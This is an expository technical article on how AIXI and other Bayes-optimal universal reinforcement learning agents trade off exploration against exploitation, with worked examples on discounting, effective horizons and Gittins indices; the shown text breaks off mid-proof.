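# Exploration, exploitation, learning and planning in AIXI and other universal reinforcement learning agents

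## The agent, its environment and the exploration problem

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can face any computable environment, meaning one whose responses a computer program could generate. The agent assigns a weight to every such environment it might be in, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and plans ahead to maximize the reward it expects under them. The definition combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts how a sequence from an unknown source will continue, and sequential decision theory finds the best course of action when the probabilities are known.

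The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and developed it in detail in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from more elementary mathematics and add the results of the two decades between the books.

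Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names universal learning and planning in stochastic environments as the agent's two key elements. These can conflict, because an agent learns only from its experience, which depends on its actions, and the most informative action is often not the one with the highest immediate reward.

Suppose someone new to a town has found a decent lunch place near work, and another opens across the street. Going back to the first, where the quality is known, is called exploitation. Trying the second is exploration, which may well mean a worse lunch today but could lead to better lunches for months. Trying it is probably worthwhile in the first week but hardly worthwhile on the last day before moving away. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement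 Learning*, a doctoral thesis on such agents, Leike (2016) calls balancing exploration and exploitation a central problem of the field.

Choosing where to eat lunch is the easy case, because a bad choice spoils only one meal and both places are still there tomorrow. Researchers call such a problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines: each reward depends only on the lever just pulled. In the long run, an agent can do nearly as well as possible with a crude rule, pulling a random lever at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and the best-looking lever otherwise.

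AIXI and related agents have to explore in environments where an action can change everything that follows. An experiment may then need a long run of deliberate steps before the agent learns anything, and it may also remove the option it was meant to improve on. Someone who quits a job to try a different one faces the same problem. It may take two years to find out whether the new job was a good idea, and the old employer will have filled the post, so there is no going back to compare.

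### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be a command to its motors, the observation a camera image, and the reward a number that a supervisor types in. Everything that has happened before step $t$ makes up the history:

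$$h_{<t}=a_1e_1a_2e_2\cdots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ for each next action after any history. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for each next percept after any history and action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is actually in. Multiplying an environment's probabilities along a history gives

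$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

the probability that $\nu$ produces these percepts when it receives these actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ itself assigns no probability. Actions and percepts come from finite sets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The range is a convenience, since stretching or shifting all rewards alike leaves the best policy the same.

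This setup resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, but the theory makes weaker assumptions about the environment. Most of the field works with Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation (the "state") contains everything relevant to what comes next. If the number of states is finite, a learner returns to the same states repeatedly and can average over its visits. In the general problem, the next percept may depend on the whole history, and no history ever recurs because each one is longer than the last. Guarantees from the simpler setting therefore do not carry over. For example, Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues on the reward that a good learner loses over $t$ steps, which is at most $dS\sqrt{At}$ up to logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ measures how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. The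 bound gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many states.

The agent also may not be able to observe everything that matters. Leike's example is a supermarket shopper who has to remember what is missing at home. The agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. A robot that drives off a cliff can't start again, unlike a program that loses a video game. The theory allows traps, which are low-reward situations from which the agent can never recover.

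The theory still has to assume that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the countable class $\mathcal M$ of environments the agent considers. This assumption is fairly weak when $\mathcal M$ is the class of all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) motivates this class by the hypothesis that the universe is computable, possibly with random noise. A more questionable assumption is that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but doubtful for a robot, whose circuits are part of the world it acts in.

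### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An agent that runs forever can collect infinite total reward, in which case total reward no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. A discount function avoids this by giving the reward at step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t\ge 0$, where the weights have a finite sum. The weight that remains from step $t$ on is $\Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$. Each weight depends only on the step at which the reward arrives, so the reward at step 100 counts for $\gamma_{100}$ whether the agent evaluates it at step 1 or step 99. The agent therefore has no reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed.

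The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big].$$

In words: a weighted average of the rewards that $\pi$ can expect in $\nu$ from this point on. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the number between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of ½ has value ½ at every age of the agent. The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy reaches, and it satisfies

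$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\nu(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\Gamma_t}.$$

For each action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, counting both the immediate reward and the best value obtainable afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest average. Unrolling the formula produces a tree that alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. This planning method is called expectimax. If the agent knew $\mu$, it would have nothing to explore, and the only remaining difficulty would be computing expectimax in $\mu$.

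How far ahead the agent effectively looks depends on the discount function. The effective horizon is

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\},$$

the number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left. Ignoring everything beyond it changes any value by at most $\varepsilon$. Three common choices behave quite differently as the agent ages:

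| Discounting | Weight $\gamma_t$ | $H_t(0.01)$ at $t=10$ | $H_t(0.01)$ at $t=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10,000 steps | equal, then zero | 9,892 | 8,911 |
| Geometric | $0.99^t$ | 459 | 459 |
| Power-type | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 990 | 99,000 |

Geometric discounting is the usual choice in practice, and its horizon stays constant over time. Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons to allow other discount functions. The first is that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and an agent should be able to do the same. The second is mathematical, because whether a policy can learn to act optimally depends on how the horizon grows.

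### Beliefs, the mixture and AIXI

The agent does not know $\mu$, so it starts with a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each environment in $\mathcal M$, with the weights adding up to 1. Averaging all the environments by these weights gives the mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

This is the probability of the percepts according to the agent's beliefs as a whole. After a history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule revises each weight:

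$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

An environment gains weight when it assigned what happened a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one. Suppose the class contains two environments, A and B, with one lever each. The lever pays out with probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and the prior puts ¾ on A and ¼ on B. The mixture probability of a payout is therefore 0.35. After one payout, the weights are 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B, and the mixture probability of another payout rises to about 0.54.

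The rule uses only percepts the agent has received. If two environments respond identically to everything the agent has tried but differently to an action it has never taken, the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, however long the history becomes.

The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, under the current weights:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

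The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ is the one that makes this average as high as possible. To find its next action, run expectimax with $\xi$ in the place of the unknown $\mu$:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a).$$

The planning tree includes how the weights will change as the agent observes more, so planning over beliefs can make an informative action worth taking for the reward it leads to later.

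AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all lower semicomputable environments, with a prior that favours simple ones. This class is a little larger than the class of computable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, possibly with no way to compute how close the approximation is. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, since a program can stop producing percepts. Some papers use the name AIXI more loosely; *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses it for the Bayes-optimal policy over any countable class.

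*Universal Artificial Intelligence* also gives the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps without discounting:

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits that turns actions into percepts. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces the past percepts and then produces one particular possible future, and shorter programs get more weight. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating maxima and sums to the left are expectimax. The programs are deterministic, but the formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

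The simplicity prior sets $w(\nu)$ proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. One way to explain the powers of two is that if we typed a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of length $\ell$ would come up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for sequence prediction, the coin-tossing distribution and the weighted mixture agree up to a constant factor. The prior follows Ockham in preferring simple explanations and Epicurus in keeping every explanation that fits the evidence. It depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length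 of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's code, and theorists have often treated that constant as harmless. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) allows that it may matter in practice. The concern is more serious for an agent that chooses its own evidence than for a passive predictor.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike proved the stronger result that no procedure, even one that can keep revising its answers, is guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's choices, although such a procedure does exist for policies within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best value. The definition serves as a standard of comparison, as perfect play does for a chess program, and *Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "gold standard" for practical general-purpose programs. Leike rejects that status because the known optimality results for AIXI either hold for every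 policy or depend on the prior, and treats AIXI as a simplified description of what a strong learner does rather than as instructions for building one. This disagreement matters less for studying exploration, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and a very broad class of hypotheses, so if it handles the trade-off badly, a shortage of either is not the cause.

### What it means to learn to act optimally

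AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward averaged over all the environments it considers, weighted by its prior. This optimality is relative to the agent's own beliefs. Judging whether the agent eventually does well in its actual environment requires a criterion that does not depend on the prior. No agent can be optimal there from the first step, because it does not yet know which environment it is in, so the natural requirement is that it become optimal in the limit.

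Write $\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the value gap at step $t$, the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one from its present history. Lattimore and Hutter introduced two criteria, at first for deterministic environments. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal M$ if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$\Delta_t\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

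It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, again for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The strong form requires the gap to tend to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) states this form for environments that involve chance. The weak form requires only the gap's running average to tend to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

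A toy case separates the two. Let an environment pay 1 for the action "up" and 0 for "down", and let the discount weights halve at every step. The policy plays "down" at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and "up" at all others. The best value is always 1. As the mistake at step 16 approaches, the gap climbs:

| Step | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap (approximate) | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

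The gap climbs to ½ again before every power of two, so it does not converge to zero and the policy fails the strong test in this environment. But each mistake adds less than 1 to the running sum of gaps, and the average gap tends to zero. It is about 0.01 after 1,024 steps and about 0.00002 after a million, so the policy passes the weak test. An agent that samples an untried action at longer and longer intervals likewise fails the strong test and passes the weak one.

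A third criterion, asymptotic optimality in mean, asks that the expected gap go to zero:

$$\mathbb E^\pi_\mu[\Delta_t]\to 0.$$

The strong form implies convergence in mean, because gaps never exceed 1. The converse fails. In a modified version of the example, a light comes on just before step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently each time, and the policy plays "down" exactly when it sees the light. The chance of a mistake at step $t$ tends to zero, so the expected gap does too. But the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the light comes on infinitely often, and each time the gap is at least ½. This violates the strong form, which requires that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays close to zero.

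Bayes-optimality does not guarantee that an agent meets any of the three criteria, and AIXI can fail them because it explores too little. Lattimore and Hutter point out a weakness in the criteria themselves, which compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has actually reached. If the agent enters a state with no reward and no exit, every policy is equally worthless from then on, so the gap drops to zero and the agent counts as optimal. They see no way to avoid this for an agent that has to learn in environments with traps.

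## How planning over beliefs produces exploration

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward, with no extra reward for trying something new. It still explores, because it works out in advance what it could learn from each action and how much more reward it could collect with that knowledge.

### The recursion, step by step

Putting the mixture $\xi$ in the place of the true environment in the formula for the optimal value gives

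$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\Gamma_t}.$$

A planner in a known environment would use the same structure. The difference is the probability at the front, which is now an average over every environment the agent considers possible:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

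These weights depend on the history. The value on the right of the recursion is for a history one step longer, ending in a percept the agent has not received yet. To compute that value, the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule as if the percept had already arrived.

So to choose a single action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Take an action it could perform now and list every percept that might follow.
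2. Compute the probability of each percept by averaging over the environments.
3. For each percept, revise the weights as if that percept had arrived.
4. With the revised weights, do the same for the following action, and continue to the end of the lifetime or until the remaining discount weight is negligible.
5. Work backwards from the end, averaging over percepts and keeping the best action wherever there is a choice.

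Exploration comes from step 3. Different imagined percepts lead to different beliefs, and the best action may depend on those beliefs. If an action could reveal something useful, the agent makes better-informed choices in the branches that follow, which raises the action's value now. When the real percept arrives, the agent adopts the weights it already computed for that branch.

In the one-line formula for AIXI, every program is deterministic, so revising the weights just means removing programs that contradict the history. Hutter (2009) points out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that AIXI has no separate learning algorithm and learns only through this removal. When planning, AIXI also removes the programs that contradict each imagined future. The number of futures grows quickly. With two actions and two percepts, twenty steps already give about a trillion paths,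 so practical versions only sample the tree of possible futures.

### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has a safe action that it knows gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. It has never tried the only other action. It believes with probability 0.3 that this action always gives a reward of 1, and with probability 0.7 that it always gives 0. If the agent tries the action and gets 0, it can return to the safe action, having lost only one step.

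Let the agent have $m$ steps to live, without discounting. Always playing safe earns $0.6m$. If the agent tries the other action first, the tree splits in two:

- With probability 0.3 the agent receives 1. The weight on the good environment jumps from 0.3 to 1, and the best plan from there is to stay with the new action, for a total of $m$.
- With probability 0.7 the agent receives 0. The weight on the good environment drops to 0, and the best plan is to go back to the safe action for the remaining $m-1$ steps, for a total of $0.6(m-1)$.

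Averaging the two branches gives

$$0.3\,m+0.7\cdot 0.6\,(m-1)=0.72m-0.42.$$

| Steps to live, $m$ | Always safe | Try the other action first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 71.58 |

Trying the new action first is worthwhile when $m \geq 4$. Each step of delay leaves one fewer step to use the result, so this agent tries the new action immediately or not at all.

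Geometric discounting leads to a similar condition. If values are scaled so that a steady reward of 0.6 is worth 0.6, trying first is worth $0.3+0.7\cdot0.6\gamma$, which exceeds 0.6 when $\gamma$ is above $5/7$, or about 0.71.

An agent that plans only one step ahead, by contrast, compares an expected reward of 0.3 with a certain 0.6 and chooses the safe action. That action gives it no information about the other one, so it faces the same comparison at the next step. It will never try the new action, even if it runs for a million steps. If the new action is the good one, the agent loses 0.4 at every step.

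A long horizon is not enough by itself either. Suppose an agent plans 1,000 steps ahead but keeps today's beliefs throughout the plan. It values the untried action at 0.3 per step, or 300 in total, compared with 600 for the safe action, so it chooses the safe action. To explore, the agent needs both enough remaining steps to use what it learns and a plan in which what it learns can change its later actions.

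One trial usually doesn't settle which environment the agent is in. The lever from the earlier example pays out with probability 0.2 in environment A and 0.8 in B, and the agent gives A weight ¾, so the expected reward of a pull is 0.35. If the safe action now gives 0.5, the first pull lowers expected immediate reward by 0.15. If the agent could pull only once and then had to commit to whichever action looked better, the pull would be worthwhile only with at least 12 steps to go. Expectimax also considers plans such as pulling again after a payout and giving up when the results turn bad. This makes the first pull worthwhile with as few as six steps to go, because part of its value is that it shows whether a second pull is worth making.

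### Why the agent needs no exploration bonus

In the first example, trying the new action lowers the immediate reward from a certain 0.6 to an expected 0.3. It also raises the expected reward at each of the remaining $m-1$ steps from 0.6 to 0.72. The information is worth $0.12(m-1)$, and the agent tries the new action when this exceeds the immediate loss of 0.3. The value of information follows from the rewards, so it doesn't have to be specified separately.

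This value can never be negative if the information is free. Let $U(x)$ be the payoff of choice $x$ and $I$ some piece of evidence. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_x\mathbb E[U(x)\mid I]\big]\;\ge\;\max_x\mathbb E[U(x)].$$

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well on average when it sees evidence before choosing, because whatever the evidence is, the agent can still make the choice it would have made without it. In the agent's actual problem, however, it gets information by taking actions, and those actions can reduce its reward.

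Many practical learners explore because their designers add a bonus to the reward, for instance for observations that are rare or hard to predict. Genewein and colleagues contrast such bonuses with AIXI, which explores only if it expects the result to be useful and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example in which maximizing an exploration bonus leads an agent to pass up information about its environment. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. The first tells it whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. The second keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a known rule, but doesn't tell it whether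 the alarm will ring. With a bonus for rarely seen observations and a horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the bonus chooses the second mode. A bonus for surprising observations has the same effect at every discount factor.

An agent planning over beliefs would not be drawn to the display. The digits have the same probabilities in every environment it considers, so seeing them does not change its weights. But it would inspect the alarm only if some reward depended on the answer. Otherwise, it would have no reason to prefer either mode.

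### The price of not knowing the environment

How much does the agent lose because it has to find out where it is? Leike proves the inequality

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t})\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^*_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

The right side is the value the agent could expect if it were about to learn which environment it is in and could then follow the best policy for that environment. The left side is the value it can expect when it has to use a single policy for all of them. That policy can learn from percepts and adapt, but in each environment it does no better than the best policy for that environment, and averaging over the environments preserves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one policy is optimal in every environment that still has positive weight.

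In the example with the safe and the untried action, an informed agent would expect $0.3\cdot 1+0.7\cdot 0.6=0.72$ per step, or $0.72m$ over $m$ steps. An agent that has to try the action to learn its reward expects $0.72m-0.42$. The difference of 0.42 is the 0.7 chance that the trial fails times the 0.6 that the safe action would have given on that step. Over a lifetime of 100 steps, this comes to about 0.004 per step. With three steps or fewer, the agent doesn't make the trial and expects 0.12 less per step than the informed agent. The gap would stay at 0.12 per step for any lifetime if a failed trial also made the safe action unavailable.

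Some of this loss is unavoidable, and no agent with the same beliefs can expect to lose less. Hutter (2009) notes that one can therefore regard AIXI as optimal by construction. On that view, theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows its environment measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge, rather than whether AIXI is a good agent.

### How the horizon governs exploration

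The less likely the agent thinks it is that a trial will succeed, the more future it needs to justify one. If the untried action is good with probability $p$ and everything else stays the same, trying it pays when

$$m>\frac{0.6\,(1-p)}{0.4\,p}.$$

| Probability that the untried action is good | Lifetime needed | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.714 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.926 |
| 0.01 | 149 | 0.9933 |
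| 0.001 | 1,499 | 0.9993 |

For small $p$, halving the probability doubles the lifetime needed. AIXI's simplicity prior halves an environment's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the only environment in which an experiment succeeds takes ten more bits to describe, the lifetime needed is therefore about a thousand times longer.

The agent may also have to go through a stretch of bad rewards before it learns anything. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) describes an example with six states in a line. The agent starts at the left end, where it earns 0 per step. Each of the next four states gives −1 per step, and the right end gives 1 in one environment and −1 in another. If the two environments have equal weight, the agent needs a discount factor above about 0.93 to head for the right end, whereas an agent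 that knew the right end was good would go at anything above 0.84. Between these two values, the agent stays at the left end only because it doesn't know what reward the right end gives.

In theory the designer can choose whatever horizon the task calls for, but in practice computation limits it, and Sunehag and Hutter argue that this brings the exploration dilemma back. In their example, an agent will play 1,000 games of Pac-Man but plans only to the end of the current one. If it knows the game perfectly, the short horizon does no harm, since playing each game as well as possible also maximizes the total. But if it still has things to learn, it doesn't consider how what it learns in this game could help in later ones, so it may settle into a poor way of playing.

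MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, had this problem. Sunehag and Hutter point out that a discount factor of 0.99999 gives an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, while the program's search ran only to the end of an episode. Simulating 100,000 steps many times for every move would have been infeasible. The program's designers made it take random actions now and then, an addition that full planning was supposed to make unnecessary.

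The first example shows how much reward an agent can lose by planning over a short window. An agent that always looks three steps ahead compares 1.74 with 1.80 and plays safe. It makes the same comparison at every step, so over a million steps it gives up about 120,000 in expected reward to avoid a trial that would have lowered its expected reward by 0.3 on one step.

### Plans the agent will keep to

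Exploring helps only if the agent later uses what it finds. The value it assigns to an experiment therefore depends on how it predicts it will act in the future, and this prediction is wrong if its preferences change before then. An agent is time consistent if it never changes its plan merely because time has passed.

Planning over a fixed-length window that moves along with the agent is not time consistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example. An agent may claim a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. If the agent values rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores later ones, it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, and waits. One step later it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again. The same happens at every step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. If the prize were in a box that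 might be empty, the agent would never find out whether it was.

With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, the values at the start of claiming the prize at the first, second, third and fourth steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. The agent therefore plans to claim it at the third step, and doing so is still the best choice when that step comes.

Lattimore and Hutter also work out exactly which discounting schemes are consistent. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to the reward at step $t$. The scheme is time consistent exactly when, for every age $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ with

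$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

As the agent ages, the weights on the remaining steps may grow or shrink only by a common factor, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. If the ratio between the weights of two future steps changed instead, one could choose a reward for each step so that the agent's preference between them would reverse. People's preferences often reverse in this way. Many prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow.

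If the weights may depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. A fixed lifetime is also consistent, but it has to be known in advance. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound showing that small departures from consistency do little harm, so rounding errors in a geometric discount won't make an agent put everything off. They add that game programs commonly search to a fixed depth and seldom have serious problems, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

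The discounting in AIXI's definition attaches one fixed weight $\gamma_t$ to each step, so it satisfies the condition automatically. The horizon can still grow as the agent gets older, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this combination. A growing horizon affects when the agent experiments. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the agent in the first example plays safe at first, because the first few steps carry so much of the total weight that wasting one would lose a lot of value. It plans to try the new action at step 5 or 6, between which it is exactly indifferent, and unlike the agent with the sliding window, it carries out its plan.

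### Older work on learning while acting

The idea of planning for what one will learn is about forty years older than AIXI. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, trace the Bayesian version of the problem to work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. Around the same time, the control engineer Alexander Feldbaum was studying systems with some properties unknown to the operator. Any input to such a system has what Feldbaum called a dual effect, because it moves the system and also changes how well the operator can estimate the unknown properties. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) identifies this dual effect with the modern trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

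Feldbaum's dual control differs from ordinary adaptive control in the same way that full expectimax differs from the planner with frozen beliefs. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that an adaptive controller accounts for past observations, while a dual controller also accounts for the observations it will make. Control theorists found exact solutions for only a few simple systems, and over the decades they came to use "dual control" for approximate methods as well.

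In reinforcement learning, the standard form of the idea is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Michael Duff's work of 2002. In an ordinary Markov decision process with unknown probabilities, the state $s$ doesn't tell the agent everything it needs, because the best action also depends on what it has learned. Duff's remedy is to add the agent's current beliefs $b$ to the state. The pair $(s,b)$ is called a hyperstate, and its optimal value satisfies

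$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V^*(s',b')\big],$$

where $P$ averages over the possible environments according to $b$, and $b'$ is the belief after seeing the move from $s$ to $s'$. The uncertain problem has become a known one in a larger space, and ordinary planning solves it. AIXI does the same thing without assuming Markov states: the history takes the place of the hyperstate, since it determines the weights.

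The larger space makes planning difficult. Arumugam and Griffiths note that the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the horizon, even for a simple finite problem. Computing an exact solution is infeasible in almost every case.

The best-known exception is the bandit problem, which John Gittins solved in 1979. Suppose there are several levers, each with its own unknown payoff, and geometric discounting. An agent might seem to need a plan over the joint beliefs about all of them. Gittins showed that it can instead compute one number for each lever, independently of the others, and pull the lever with the highest number. This number is the Gittins index:

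$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k r_k\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k\big]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling the lever, and it may depend on the results so far. The index is the steady payment that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the lever first, with the option of switching to the payment later.

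For the untried action in the first example, the best rule is to stop after a 0 and otherwise never, which gives

$$G=\frac{0.3}{1-0.7\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0$, the agent cares only about the current step and the index is 0.3, the expected reward. The index rises to 0.6 at $\gamma=5/7$, where the agent was indifferent earlier, and to about 0.81 at $\gamma=0.9$. The chance to learn adds the amount above 0.3. In this example, the agent's beliefs and discount factor therefore determine the right size of an exploration bonus.

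This works because pulling one lever doesn't change the others. In a general environment, an action may change which experiments remain possible, so the problem no longer splits into independent parts. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto suggest approximating optimal learning by treating a larger problem as a set of bandits near the current state.

### Does this solve the trade-off?

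Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". The agent starts out very uncertain, and actions that reduce its uncertainty help it get more reward later, so these actions already have a high expected reward.

Yegon Kim makes a similar argument in the blog post *Emergent Exploration*, using a two-state example in which exploration arises from pure exploitation. State A gives a reward of 0. State B gives either 1 on every step or −1 on every step, with equal probability. An agent that starts in A can go to B, stay if the reward is 1, and otherwise return. Over $L$ steps, this plan has an expected total reward of $0.5(L-1)$, which is more than the 0 from staying in A whenever $L$ is greater than 1. In this example, trying B does not lower the expected immediate reward, so one further step is enough to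 justify it.

Kim thinks the same should hold for agents that don't plan with a model. If training covers varied tasks and gives early actions credit for much later rewards, an agent can learn to explore because policies that explore score better. Kim adds that a learner may still need an exploration bonus during training to find a policy that explores well, even if that policy doesn't need the bonus afterwards.

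Some experiments seem to show that agents explore even without a horizon. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents with a memory, trained only to maximize reward, did about as well on bandit problems as strong exploration methods, even when training gave no credit for later rewards. This is consistent with the calculation for the one-step planner, which compares exact expected values and so never tries the worse-looking action. The paper proposes that its agents instead behave as though they picked a plausible hypothesis at random and acted on it, which makes them try different things without planning to. This substitute for planned exploration became less accurate as rewards depended on longer sequences of actions, and the discount factor still mattered in multi-step tasks.

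Leike notes that the Bayes-optimal policy explores whenever exploring is optimal under its beliefs, although it is commonly treated as a pure exploitation strategy. In general classes of environments, however, it does not explore completely, so I would read "solved" narrowly.

The plan balances exploration and exploitation optimally for the agent's beliefs and horizon, both of which the designer chooses. Suppose the agent in the first example gives the good environment a weight of 0.01 and has a horizon of 100 steps. A trial is justified only with at least 149 steps, so the agent takes the safe action every time. If the untried action is in fact the good one, the agent loses 0.4 at every step. Its observations never change its beliefs, because the safe action gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments.

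## Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent that has stopped exploring still learns from the results of its own actions, and in the long run it predicts those results correctly. But it may never find out how much more reward it could have received by acting differently, even if it has unlimited computing power and its hypotheses include the true environment.

### What the agent does learn

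Let an agent follow any policy $\pi$ in any environment $\mu$ from its class. Then, with probability 1,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

The value that the agent expects from its policy approaches the value the policy really has. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* already contained a weaker version, in which only the expected difference goes to zero. Leike's proof has three steps:

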